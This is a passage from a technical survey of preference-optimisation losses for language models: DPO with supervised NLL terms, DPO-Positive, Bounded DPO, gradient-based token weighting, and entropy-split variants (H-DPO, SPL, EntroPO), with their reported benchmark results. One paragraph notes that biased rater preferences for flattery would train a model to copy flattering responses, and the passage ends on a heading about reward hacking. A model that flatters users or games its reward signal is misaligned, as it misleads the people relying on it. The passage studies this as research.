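These figures assume that the NLL term sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens. Some implementations average them instead, which makes the term much weaker. For a preferred response of 40 tokens, an averaged term with $\alpha = 1$ adds only 0.025 to the upward weight, half of what DPO contributes at the start of training. Coefficients from different papers therefore can't be compared without knowing whether each paper sums or averages.

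Large developers have adopted the term. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3.1 models, gives it a coefficient of 0.2. Meta used it to keep the format of the model's answers intact and to stop the preferred responses from losing probability. Its researchers also removed formatting tokens from the DPO loss, because the loss pushes the probability of a token that occurs in both responses up and down at once.

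The NLL term trains the model to imitate the preferred response even when both responses in the pair are poor. To guard against this, NVIDIA used a reward model to select pairs with high-quality preferred responses where no ground truth was available, according to its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). In a later stage, with a different preference loss, NVIDIA cut the NLL coefficient to 0.00001. By contrast, *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) reports an NLL coefficient of $\alpha = 1$ for an 8-billion-parameter model that evaluates other models' answers.

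### The supervised term as an adversary

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) justified the NLL term theoretically in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. They begin with an example that has three possible responses and a single label marking the best response as preferred to the middling one. As in the three-response example from Rafailov and colleagues, the DPO loss leaves the third response unconstrained, so a policy can be optimal under that loss while giving half its probability to the third response, which is worthless. Adding the NLL of the best response to the loss rules out that policy.

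The general argument treats training as a game between the policy and an adversary who chooses the reward function $r$:

$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{ \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big] - \eta\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r) \Big\}$$

Here $y$ comes from the policy, $y'$ comes from a baseline policy, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r)$ is the Bradley-Terry loss of $r$ on the comparisons. The adversary chooses a reward function that makes the policy look worse than the baseline, but is penalised if that function fits the comparisons badly. It can assign low rewards with little penalty only to responses that the comparisons hardly cover, so the policy gains nothing by moving probability to them. This is a form of pessimism, and a later section covers the wider theory.

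The game looks impossible to play with a language model, but it simplifies. Suppose the order of the maximum and the minimum can be swapped. For a fixed reward, the best policy is then the one from the derivation of DPO, and the highest value of reward minus KL penalty is $\beta \log Z(x)$. Writing the baseline's reward in terms of that policy gives

$$\beta \log Z(x) - r(x,y') = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)}$$

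The reference probability is a constant and can be dropped, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}$ becomes the DPO loss. The objective is then the DPO loss plus $\eta\beta$ times the NLL of the baseline's responses. If the baseline is the distribution of preferred responses in the dataset, this objective equals the combined loss above with $\alpha = \eta\beta$.

The proof assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model for some true reward between 0 and $R$, and that the set of candidate reward functions contains that reward. The set must also be compact and satisfy a condition close to convexity, which permits the swap. The comparisons must cover the benchmark policy, but need not cover every policy. Under these assumptions, with high probability, the trained policy's expected true reward falls short of the benchmark's by at most an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number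 of comparisons.

The bound is loose. It contains the factor $(1 + e^R)^2$, which is about 14 when $R = 1$ and about 22,000 when $R = 5$. In the theorem, $\eta$ and $\beta$ both shrink as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so $\alpha$ shrinks as $1/N$, whereas developers choose $\alpha$ by trial and error. More importantly, the theorem treats labels as noisy but unbiased evidence of the true reward. If raters consistently favour flattery, flattery becomes part of the true reward, and the NLL term trains the model to copy the flattering responses. The theorem therefore covers over-optimisation caused by too little data, but not reward hacking caused by a biased preference signal.

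Liu and colleagues also tested the loss on two chat models of about 7 billion parameters, one built on Mistral and one on Gemma. The NLL term kept the preferred responses more likely than DPO did. On AlpacaEval 2, it raised the length-corrected win rate from 21.2% to 23.3% for the Mistral model, but only from 15.4% to 15.5% for the Gemma model. On 150 held-out prompts for each model, with GPT-4 as the judge, the regularised version beat the DPO version by 56% to 44% and by 54% to 46%, margins that could easily be due to chance. The clearest gain was in the Gemma model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, which rose from 45.3% to 49.9%. Its score on basic Python programming stayed at 54.2%.

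### DPO-Positive and near-identical pairs

The NLL term keeps pushing even when the preferred response is already more likely than it was before training. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, pushes only when that response has lost ground:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta m - \lambda \max\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right)$$

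The motive was a failure of DPO on pairs that differ in only a few tokens, which are common in mathematics. For example, the responses "12 × 3 = 36" and "12 × 3 = 38" share the same prompt and the same tokens up to the final number, so the log-probabilities of those shared tokens cancel out of the margin. The loss falls as 36 becomes more likely relative to 38, but it doesn't rise if training also makes "12 × 3 =" less likely. This cancellation is exact, though Razin and colleagues showed that textual similarity doesn't fully explain likelihood displacement.

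The first section gave two versions of a trained model with the same DPO loss of 0.403. In one, the preferred response had a log-ratio of +2, so DPO-Positive does not change the loss. In the other, the log-ratio was −5. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 5$, this gives a penalty of 2.5, which lowers the expression inside the sigmoid from 0.7 to −1.8 and raises the loss to 1.95. The gradient then pushes the preferred response up six times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down.

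The preferred response can still fall below its reference probability if its margin over the rejected response grows enough to offset the penalty. With $\lambda = 5$, the loss stays the same if the rejected response's log-probability falls by six units for each unit that the preferred response's log-probability falls below the reference. Cho and colleagues tested the penalty on a small network with four prompts and four responses to each. DPO-Positive stopped the preferred responses from losing probability, but on one prompt it barely raised that probability. Like DPO, it also failed to suppress some responses outside the training pairs.

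Bounded DPO replaces the trained model's probability of the rejected response with a mixture, $\lambda\pi_\theta + (1-\lambda)\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, where $\lambda$ lies between zero and one. The mixture cannot fall below $(1-\lambda)$ times the reference probability, so pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero soon does little to reduce the loss. With a single pair, and provided the loss never rises during training, the preferred response keeps at least $(1-\lambda)$ of its reference probability, which is half at the recommended $\lambda = 0.5$.

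DPO-Positive is often abbreviated to DPOP, but *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses the same acronym for a different method. This method penalises the response that the reference policy produces by always choosing the most likely next token. The penalty applies to that response, which might gain the lost probability, and not to the preferred response.

### How hard to push each response

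All these losses can be compared by the ratio $d_w/d_l$, where $d_w$ is how hard the loss pushes the preferred response up and $d_l$ is how hard it pushes the rejected one down. For DPO the ratio is always 1. The NLL term makes it $1 + \alpha/(\beta\sigma(-\beta m))$, which grows as the margin widens. In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) derived the ratios that lower the likelihood of the rejected response without lowering that of the preferred one.

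Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. Under a small training step, the log-probabilities change at the rates

$$\dot z_w = d_w \lVert s_w \rVert^2 - d_l \langle s_w, s_l \rangle, \qquad \dot z_l = d_w \langle s_w, s_l \rangle - d_l \lVert s_l \rVert^2$$

In the expression for the preferred response, $d_w \lVert s_w \rVert^2$ is the direct effect of pushing it up. The other part is a side effect of pushing the rejected response down, and it is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. Write $\rho$ for the cosine of the angle between them, which is usually positive. The preferred response does not fall and the rejected one does not rise if

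$$\rho\, \frac{\lVert s_l \rVert}{\lVert s_w \rVert} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\, \frac{\lVert s_l \rVert}{\lVert s_w \rVert}$$

Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. If $\rho = 0.8$ and the rejected response's gradient is 1.5 times as long as the preferred one's, the band runs from 1.2 to 1.875. DPO's ratio of 1 lies below it, so both responses lose probability. An NLL term with $\alpha = 1$, averaged over 40 tokens, gives a ratio of 1.5 at the start, inside the band. By the time $\beta m$ reaches 3, the ratio is 6.3, and if the gradients have kept their proportions, both responses become more likely. Chen and colleagues saw this happen with CPO, whose loss includes such a term.

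The condition at the lower edge of the band has the same form as a positive CHES score from earlier work. DPO lowers the likelihood of the preferred response when $\langle s_w, s_l \rangle$ exceeds $\lVert s_w \rVert^2$, where CHES uses the model's internal states instead of parameter gradients.

Their remedy, reward calibration, steers the ratio towards $\lVert s_l \rVert / \lVert s_w \rVert$, the middle of the band. In the example it multiplies the preferred response's gradient by 1.22 and the rejected one's by 0.82, raising DPO's ratio from 1 to 1.5. The loss value does not change. To save computation, the method estimates the gradient lengths from the model's last layer and smooths them over training steps. On Mistral-7B it lengthened training from about 11 hours to 11.4.

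With Mistral-7B, calibration raised DPO's average score on six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4, but the uncalibrated run had collapsed, scoring 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing gets about 25%. SimPO scored 36.4 with or without calibration. With Qwen2.5-7B, where DPO trained normally, calibration raised DPO's average from 44.8 to 45.3. Calibration seems useful for preventing a failed run, but it adds little when training already works.

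The band is narrow for the pairs that motivated DPO-Positive, in which the two responses are nearly identical. Their gradients are then nearly identical too, so $\rho$ approaches 1. At $\rho = 0.99$, the upper edge of the band is only 2% above the lower edge. Changing the weight of whole responses can therefore hardly separate such a pair.

### Weights for individual tokens

A rejected response may contain nine correct steps and one mistake, and DPO penalises all ten. GAW-PO, from Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, weakens the penalty on the tokens worth keeping. For each rejected token, it takes the gradient of that token's log-probability and computes its dot product with the gradient of the preferred response in the same pair. It does the same with the average gradient of all preferred responses in the dataset, and the larger result is the token's score $s_t$. A high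 score means that penalising the token would undo some of what the model is supposed to learn. The token's weight in the rejected response's log-ratio is

$$w_t = \sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|}\right)$$

One prompt in the dataset asked for only a JSON array, but the rejected response wrapped the array in a code block. The marker that opened the code block received a high weight, while the correctly copied drug names inside the array received low weights.

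The formula keeps every weight between 0.27 and 0.73, so even the worst token gets a lighter penalty than under DPO. The weights averaged 0.489, so GAW-PO roughly halves the penalty on rejected responses as well as redistributing it across their tokens.

Dutulescu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs and tested it on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. At $\beta = 0.1$, GAW-PO averaged 42.0 against 41.0 for DPO. The comparison is uneven because GAW-PO's learning rate was five times DPO's.

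Their sweep over $\beta$, with the same learning rate for both methods, is more informative. They tried seven values from 0.2 down to 0.002. The two methods performed similarly at the high end, which suggests that the learning rate explains much of the gain at 0.1. DPO peaked at about 0.02, then deteriorated sharply, and at 0.002 the model had lost almost all of its ability. GAW-PO kept improving as $\beta$ fell and reached its best average, 47.8, at 0.002, above DPO's best. People usually set a high $\beta$ because drifting from the reference policy harms the model. In this experiment, much of the harm came from how DPO penalised rejected responses, and a model trained with a gentler penalty did better with a much weaker constraint towards the reference.

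Two control runs at $\beta = 0.002$ separate the effects of halving the penalty and redistributing it:

| Weights on rejected tokens | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (coding) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-aligned (GAW-PO) | 47.8 | 75.4 |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.7 | 62.4 |
| Random, between 0 and 1 | 44.5 | 53.9 |

A uniform weight, which sets the ratio of the two pushes to about 2, was enough to prevent the collapse. Choosing the weights by gradient added 2.1 points, more than half of which came from HumanEval+. Computing these weights took 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, though a developer can reuse them in later runs on the same data. They are also computed from the model before training and stay fixed while the model changes.

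### Likelihood, quality and diversity

Shi and colleagues found that answers were best when the likelihood of preferred responses was in the middle of its range. The benchmark scores of these methods fit that finding better than they fit the idea that more likelihood is always good. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with four losses and measured how well they followed checkable instructions (IFEval) and solved school maths problems (GSM8K):

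| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with NLL term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

The NLL term pushes hardest to keep the preferred response likely, yet it scored below plain DPO on GSM8K, the benchmark on which Liu and colleagues saw their clearest gain. DPO-Positive beat DPO with the smaller model and lost to it with the larger one. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a point or less may be noise. Reward calibration was also designed to change how the likelihoods move, but it hardly changed the scores of methods that already trained well.

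Making the preferred response highly likely also reduces diversity. The NLL term is lowest when the model gives the preferred response a probability of 1. Preference datasets often have only one preferred response per prompt, in which case a model that reached this minimum would always give the same answer to a training prompt, with zero entropy. In an extreme test, Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. With the NLL term, the probability of the preferred responses rose towards 100%, and the model ended up far from the reference policy, as it did with plain DPO. With DPO-Positive and Bounded DPO, the model stayed close to the reference policy.

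Developers seldom train for more than a few passes, so the effect will usually be milder. Neither Cho and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues measured how varied their models' answers were, so the best evidence on lost variety is still the trade-off that Shi and colleagues found between varied text and factual accuracy. On that evidence, an NLL term suits a model that mainly has to recall facts or keep to a format. For open-ended writing, DPO-Positive looks like the safer choice, because its penalty disappears once the preferred response returns to its reference probability.

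## Entropy terms

Supervised terms can leave a model's probability concentrated on a single response. To encourage a wider spread, several groups have given the entropy and cross-entropy terms in DPO's KL penalty separate coefficients instead of a single β.

### Splitting the KL penalty

With a coefficient α for the entropy and β for the cross-entropy, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

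For a single prompt, maximising this is the same as minimising the average, over the policy's own responses, of

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log\Big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}\Big)$$

As in DPO's derivation, dividing the expression in the large brackets by its sum $Z(x)$ gives the best policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$$

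Solving for the reward gives $r = \alpha \log \pi^* - \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} + \alpha \log Z$. The last term cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, as it does for DPO, and leaves the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\alpha \Delta_\theta - \beta \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

As before, $\Delta_\theta$ and $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected response, under the trained model and the reference policy respectively. The change adds one number to the DPO code.

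Three methods use this loss in different notation. Omura and colleagues call their method H-DPO and write the entropy coefficient as αβ, so their α equals α/β in the formulas above. Slocum and colleagues use the notation given here and call their method Soft Preference Learning (SPL). Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, add an entropy bonus with coefficient λ to a KL penalty with coefficient γ. The penalty already contains an entropy term, so the total entropy coefficient is ζ = λ + γ. Their method, EntroPO, sums the log-probabilities over all the actions a coding agent takes.

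| Method | Entropy coefficient | Cross-entropy coefficient | Global temperature | Values used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-DPO | αβ | β | α | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| SPL | α | β | α/β | 1 to 11 |
| EntroPO | ζ | γ | ζ/γ | 1.1 by default |

The ratio α/β is called the global temperature because, for a fixed β, the new optimum is DPO's optimal policy raised to the power β/α and rescaled. A global temperature above 1 flattens the distribution over whole responses, and one below 1 sharpens it. Omura and colleagues mainly recommend values slightly below 1, whereas SPL and EntroPO use values above 1.

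### The 80/20 example

Suppose again that 80% of raters prefer the first of two responses, the reference policy rates them equally, and β = 0.1. The reward gap is log 4, so the optimal policy favours the majority's choice by odds of $4^{1/\alpha}$ to 1:

| Entropy coefficient α | Global temperature | Odds for the majority's choice | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.9 | 4.9 million to 1 | 99.99998% |
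| 0.1 (DPO) | 1 | 1.05 million to 1 | 99.9999% |
| 0.11 | 1.1 | 297,000 to 1 | 99.9997% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 10 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

The policy matches the raters only when the entropy coefficient is 1, which requires a global temperature of 10 at β = 0.1. A temperature of 1.1 or 1.2 gave some of the best results in experiments, but it hardly changes the outcome for this pair.

Even with α = 1, the match depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy favours the minority's choice by 9 to 1, the optimal policy includes those odds raised to the power 0.1, which lowers the majority's share from 80% to 76%. Slocum and colleagues therefore describe the result as proportional representation weighted by the reference policy.

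Slocum and colleagues found that SPL worked best in training with α between DPO's setting and 1, and they suggest that noisy labels may be one reason.

### Pairs with a single label

An optimum of 80% is attainable only if the data show that 80% of raters agree. For a pair with one label, the slope of the new loss with respect to $\Delta_\theta$ is

$$-\alpha\, \sigma\big(-(\alpha \Delta_\theta - \beta \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

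This approaches zero as $\Delta_\theta$ grows but never reaches it. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) gives DPO's slope with respect to the log-ratio margin $m$ as $-\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$, which also approaches zero as $m$ grows without reaching it. Separate coefficients therefore don't give the loss a finite optimum, whatever the value of α.

The entropy coefficient affects how confident the model is when training stops. With equal reference probabilities, the loss falls to 0.007 when $\alpha \Delta_\theta = 5$. A model trained to that loss with α = 0.1 favours the labelled response by $e^{50}$ to 1, and one trained with α = 0.2 by $e^{25}$ to 1. With α = 1 the odds are 148 to 1, or 99.3%. This is far less extreme than DPO but well above the calibrated 80%, and further training would raise it. At any given loss, a higher α divides the model's log-odds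 by a constant but does not limit how large they can grow. To get 80%, a developer still needs conflicting labels or some other limit on the margin.

The entropy term in the original objective covers every response the policy might generate. After the substitution, the loss contains only the log-probabilities of two recorded responses, so it no longer measures entropy. The new loss also does not prevent likelihood displacement, because each step still gives equal weight to raising the preferred response's log-probability and lowering the rejected one's.

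Splitting the coefficients also changes the start of training. Before the first step, $\Delta_\theta$ equals $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so the expression inside the sigmoid is $(\alpha - \beta)\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, whereas in DPO it is zero. Suppose the reference policy favours the rejected response by 30 units of log-probability, which is possible for long responses. With β = 0.1 and a global temperature of 2, the pair's gradient weight starts at 0.95 instead of 0.5. Training for a flatter policy therefore gives more initial weight to pairs where the reference policy disagrees with the label, including any that the rater mislabelled. A global temperature of 0.9 lowers the starting weight in this example to 0.43.

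### Whole responses and single tokens

Developers can already make a model's output more varied, without further training, by raising the sampling temperature t. At each position, they raise every next-token probability to the power 1/t and rescale the results to sum to 1. However, the text soon deteriorates at temperatures above 1.

Raising the sampling temperature flattens the token distribution at every position by the same rule, including in the middle of a word, where only one token makes sense. If this raises the chance of a nonsensical token from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of at least one such token in a 300-token response rises from 26% to 95%. The model also has to continue from the damaged text.

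A global temperature rescales the probabilities of complete responses. Slocum and colleagues point out that this keeps responses in the same order of probability, so the best ones under DPO remain the most likely. Token-level temperature can change the order. Suppose response X begins with a token of 40% probability and every later token is certain. Response Y begins with a token of 60% probability, then one of 70%, with the other 30% split evenly among 30 unsuitable tokens. Y is slightly more likely, at 42% to 40%. At a token temperature of 2, Y falls to 12% while X rises to 45%.

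However, preserving the order does not guarantee fluency. An exact global temperature of 2 would leave Y just ahead of X, at 18.0% to 17.5%, but the 30 unsuitable responses would together receive 64%, compared with 43% under the token temperature. The theoretically optimal policy can therefore be less fluent than a model sampled at the same token temperature.

A better explanation for SPL's fluency is that its loss compares only the responses in its training pairs, which are largely fluent, so it does not directly reward making nonsense more likely. The model can learn to spread probability over several ways to open a story while keeping nearly all of it on one ending for a partly written word, whereas a sampling temperature applies the same scaling in both cases.

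### Diversity and quality with SPL

Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral chat model on HH-RLHF with β = 0.1 and eight global temperatures from 1 to 11. They compared it with the DPO model sampled at token temperatures from 1 to 1.5. To measure diversity, they generated 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They calculated how far apart the responses were in an embedding space, which places texts with similar meanings close together, and asked GPT-4o mini to rate how much the responses differed in logic and content.

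The three measures of quality were the win rate on Arena-Hard, the average score from a reward model, and the cross-entropy with the reference policy. SPL had a better trade-off than DPO with a raised token temperature on all nine combinations of a quality measure and a diversity measure. Some sampling methods make high token temperatures safer by discarding unlikely tokens first. SPL beat all the tested methods of this kind on six of the nine combinations.

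The difference shows in short stories about a doctor and a relative. DPO's stories were well formed but tended to reuse the same name and family relationship. At a token temperature of 1.4, the names varied more, but some stories broke down into fragments of code and non-words. SPL at a global temperature of 2 produced varied stories in mostly normal English, though coherence suffered a little. One story introduced an estranged brother without explaining who he was.

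SPL also made political answers more varied. The researchers generated 32 responses to each of 60 Political Compass test statements, and GPT-4o mini rated how strongly each response agreed with the statement. SPL with a global temperature of 2 produced a similar spread of opinions to a token temperature of 1.4, but its responses were more coherent. Both spreads were wider than ordinary DPO's.

SPL did less well in a later comparison. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, trained four Qwen and Llama models on UltraFeedback and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. SPL was more diverse than the standard method in most cases, but its results varied greatly between base models. On Llama-3.1-8B it had the lowest diversity of all the methods compared. On that model and a smaller Llama, its answers were also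 worse than those of the model before preference tuning. SPL's advantage on Mistral may therefore not carry over to other models without retuning.

### Repeated attempts at hard problems

Diversity is useful when a model can make many attempts and a checker can recognise a correct one. Slocum and colleagues trained another Mistral model on UltraFeedback and sampled 128 solutions to each problem, using 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark. They called a GSM8K problem easy if a comparison model needed at most four attempts to solve it, and hard if it needed more than 64. The table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one attempt was correct:

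| Problems and attempts | DPO | DPO, token temperature 1.1 | SPL, global temperature 1.1 | SPL, global temperature 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy GSM8K, 1 attempt | 34.2 | 26.4 | 24.3 | 21.9 |
| Easy GSM8K, 128 attempts | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| Medium GSM8K, 128 attempts | 85.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| Hard GSM8K, 1 attempt | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Hard GSM8K, 128 attempts | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
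| Hard MATH, 128 attempts | 28.0 | 30.6 | 29.2 | 31.9 |

A global temperature of 1.1 raised the share of hard GSM8K problems solved within 128 attempts by almost ten percentage points over DPO, but slightly lowered the share solved on the first attempt. Flattening the distribution helps over many attempts because it gives the model a small chance of solving some problems it would otherwise never solve. A model with probability $p$ of solving a problem in one attempt succeeds at least once in $N$ attempts with probability $1 - (1-p)^N$. For example, a model that solves one hard problem 2.8% of the time and another never averages 1.4% on a single attempt and 49% over 128. A flatter model that solves each problem 1.2% of the time does slightly worse on a single attempt but averages 79% over 128.

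The flatter SPL model also produced more distinct solutions than DPO, with 17% more on GSM8K and 10% more on MATH. Between 30% and 40% of DPO's final solutions repeated earlier ones.

DPO remained the best choice for most other uses, leading on easy problems with few attempts and on medium problems at every number of attempts. The best global temperature also varied by benchmark. Raising the temperature from 1.1 to 1.2 left SPL below DPO on hard GSM8K problems, but 1.2 was better on hard MATH problems. With only 200 problems per benchmark, some of these differences may be noise.

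SPL's lead over token-level temperature in the table also did not fully hold when the researchers added min-p sampling, which discards tokens far less likely than the most likely one. With min-p, DPO did best on hard GSM8K and SPL did best on hard MATH. Developers can use min-p without retraining the model, so it is worth trying first.

### SPL and answer over-confidence

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether flattening makes a model's confidence in its answers more accurate. They used TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions, and MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects. The model answered each multiple-choice question with a letter, and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to A, B, C and D with how often it was right.

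After DPO, the model had a higher expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, than the supervised model it started from. Raising the global temperature lowered the error, eventually below the supervised model's, with similar accuracy. At temperatures slightly above 1, accuracy was also a little higher than DPO's.

This supports their prediction that DPO's sharpness contributes to answer over-confidence, but it does not show that the remedy requires retraining. When an answer is a single letter, the whole response is one token, so token temperatures do not cause the fluency problem. The researchers describe token-level temperature as effective for multiple-choice questions, but their calibration test compared SPL only with DPO and the supervised model. The lower ECE also does not follow from the 80/20 theory, which concerns raters' preferences and not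 the truth of answers.

### Sharpening with H-DPO

Omura and colleagues argue for less entropy. They fitted a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks by minimising the KL divergence from the curve to the distribution. When the peaks were four units apart, the best curve covered both peaks and put much of its probability in the region between them. Reducing the entropy coefficient to 0.6 moved the curve onto one peak. In a language model, the region between the peaks would correspond to text to which the reference policy assigns low probability.

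The analogy depends on the bell curve being too simple to fit both peaks, whereas a policy that can represent any distribution can copy the reference policy exactly. Omura and colleagues also give a more practical reason for sharpening, which is that developers often sample at temperatures below 1 to improve accuracy. H-DPO builds this sharpness into training.

They trained a Mistral-based model on UltraFeedback with β = 0.01, using three random seeds. Accuracy is in per cent, and entropy is the average per token at a sampling temperature of 1:

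| Global temperature | GSM8K | HumanEval (coding) | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 31.9 | 59.9 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 32.3 | 60.9 | 1.11 |
| 0.95 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 32.4 | 60.2 | 1.22 |
| 1 (DPO) | 26.4 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 59.6 | 1.32 |
| 1.1 | – | – | – | – | 1.48 |
| 1.2 | – | – | – | – | 1.72 |

The coefficient controls entropy as intended, but the accuracy gains are less certain. On GSM8K, a global temperature of 0.9 added 2.4 points, with standard errors of 1.8 points for DPO and 2.3 for H-DPO. At a temperature of 0.95, the gains of 1.9 points on HumanEval and 0.5 on MMLU-Pro are larger relative to their errors.

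One of their control experiments raises further doubt. To test whether tuning β would work as well, they trained DPO with β = 0.009. This gives the trained model's log-probabilities the same coefficient as in H-DPO at a temperature of 0.9, so the two losses differ only in whether they multiply $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ by 0.009 or 0.01. Even if $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is 50, the expression inside the sigmoid differs by only 0.05. Yet H-DPO scored 29.6% on HumanEval and 28.8% on GSM8K, while DPO scored 26.4% and 25.1%. Omura and colleagues conclude that tuning β cannot replace tuning the entropy. But the losses are so similar that the gap could also come from variation between training runs that three seeds are too few to reveal.

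In a second experiment, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on human preferences, a temperature of 0.9 raised the IFEval score from 22.6% to 23.7%. The HumanEval score fell from 2.7% to 0.6%, although results from a model this weak are little evidence about coding.

Omura and colleagues also measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is correct:

| | GSM8K | HumanEval |
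|---|---|---|
| Global temperature below 1 | Generally better than DPO | Almost no difference from DPO at large k |
| Global temperature of 1.1 | No reported advantage | Better than DPO when k exceeds 100 |

On GSM8K, DPO usually did best at a sampling temperature of 0.5. The model trained at a global temperature of 0.8 did best at a sampling temperature of 1 when $k$ was large. On MMLU-Pro, the sharper models had higher entropy than DPO at the same accuracy, because they could be sampled at a higher temperature. Training a sharper model can therefore produce more varied output if the developer samples at a higher temperature.

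This seems to contradict SPL's result on GSM8K, but the tests were different. Slocum and colleagues found that flattening helped only on the hard problems, and DPO did better on the rest. Omura and colleagues averaged over 200 problems without separating them by difficulty, and tried several sampling temperatures for each model. Their β was also ten times smaller, so their DPO model's theoretical optimum was already much sharper. They recommend choosing the global temperature for each task by first training with ordinary DPO and then varying the sampling temperature. If lower sampling temperatures improve results, they suggest a global temperature slightly below 1. If lower sampling temperatures hurt, they suggest one above 1.

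### Coding agents

A coding agent can often fix a bug in more than one correct way. At DPO's optimum, two responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy, so if one correct fix was ten times as likely as another before training, it still is afterwards. With EntroPO's default coefficients, ζ = 0.11 and γ = 0.1, that ratio falls to 8.1. Yu and colleagues say this promotes diversity specifically among correct solutions.

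However, the formula raises rare attempts relative to common ones by the same factor whether the attempts are correct or wrong. It also weakens the preference for correctness. If a correct fix earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the reward multiplies the correct fix's odds by about 22,000 under DPO but by about 8,900 under EntroPO. This weaker preference does little harm when tests can filter the attempts afterwards.

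Yu and colleagues labelled an attempt as preferred if its final code passed a set of tests and the other attempt's code failed. These labels never conflict, so the loss has no finite optimum for any pair, just as it has none for a pair with a single label. Any benefit from the entropy coefficient must therefore come from where training stops, not from the theoretical optimum.

They tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The figures are the percentages of issues resolved. In the last column, a selector chose one of 16 attempts using regression tests, another model's judgement and the number of steps:

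| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | EntroPO | EntroPO, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.4 | 4.9 | 11.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 7.0 | 10.5 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 43.8 | 49.8 | 57.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 51.5 | 52.5 | 57.5 |

These gains combine the effects of preference training, the entropy coefficient and the selector. Comparing EntroPO with multi-turn DPO comes closer to isolating the entropy coefficient. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, EntroPO resolved more issues than multi-turn DPO with one attempt, and its lead grew as the number of attempts rose to 16. In a test with the 4-billion-parameter model, EntroPO's attempts at the same issue were also less alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.86 between the model's internal representations of two attempts, against 0.91 for multi-turn DPO.

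Raising the sampling temperature did not reproduce the benefit of training with extra entropy. Yu and colleagues took a model trained without the extra entropy, using KTO, a loss for single responses labelled good or bad, and sampled from it at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.8. It never performed as well as the version with extra entropy, and its performance declined above 0.9. Agents are especially vulnerable to stray tokens because they have to write exact commands and edits.

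### Entropy and reward hacking

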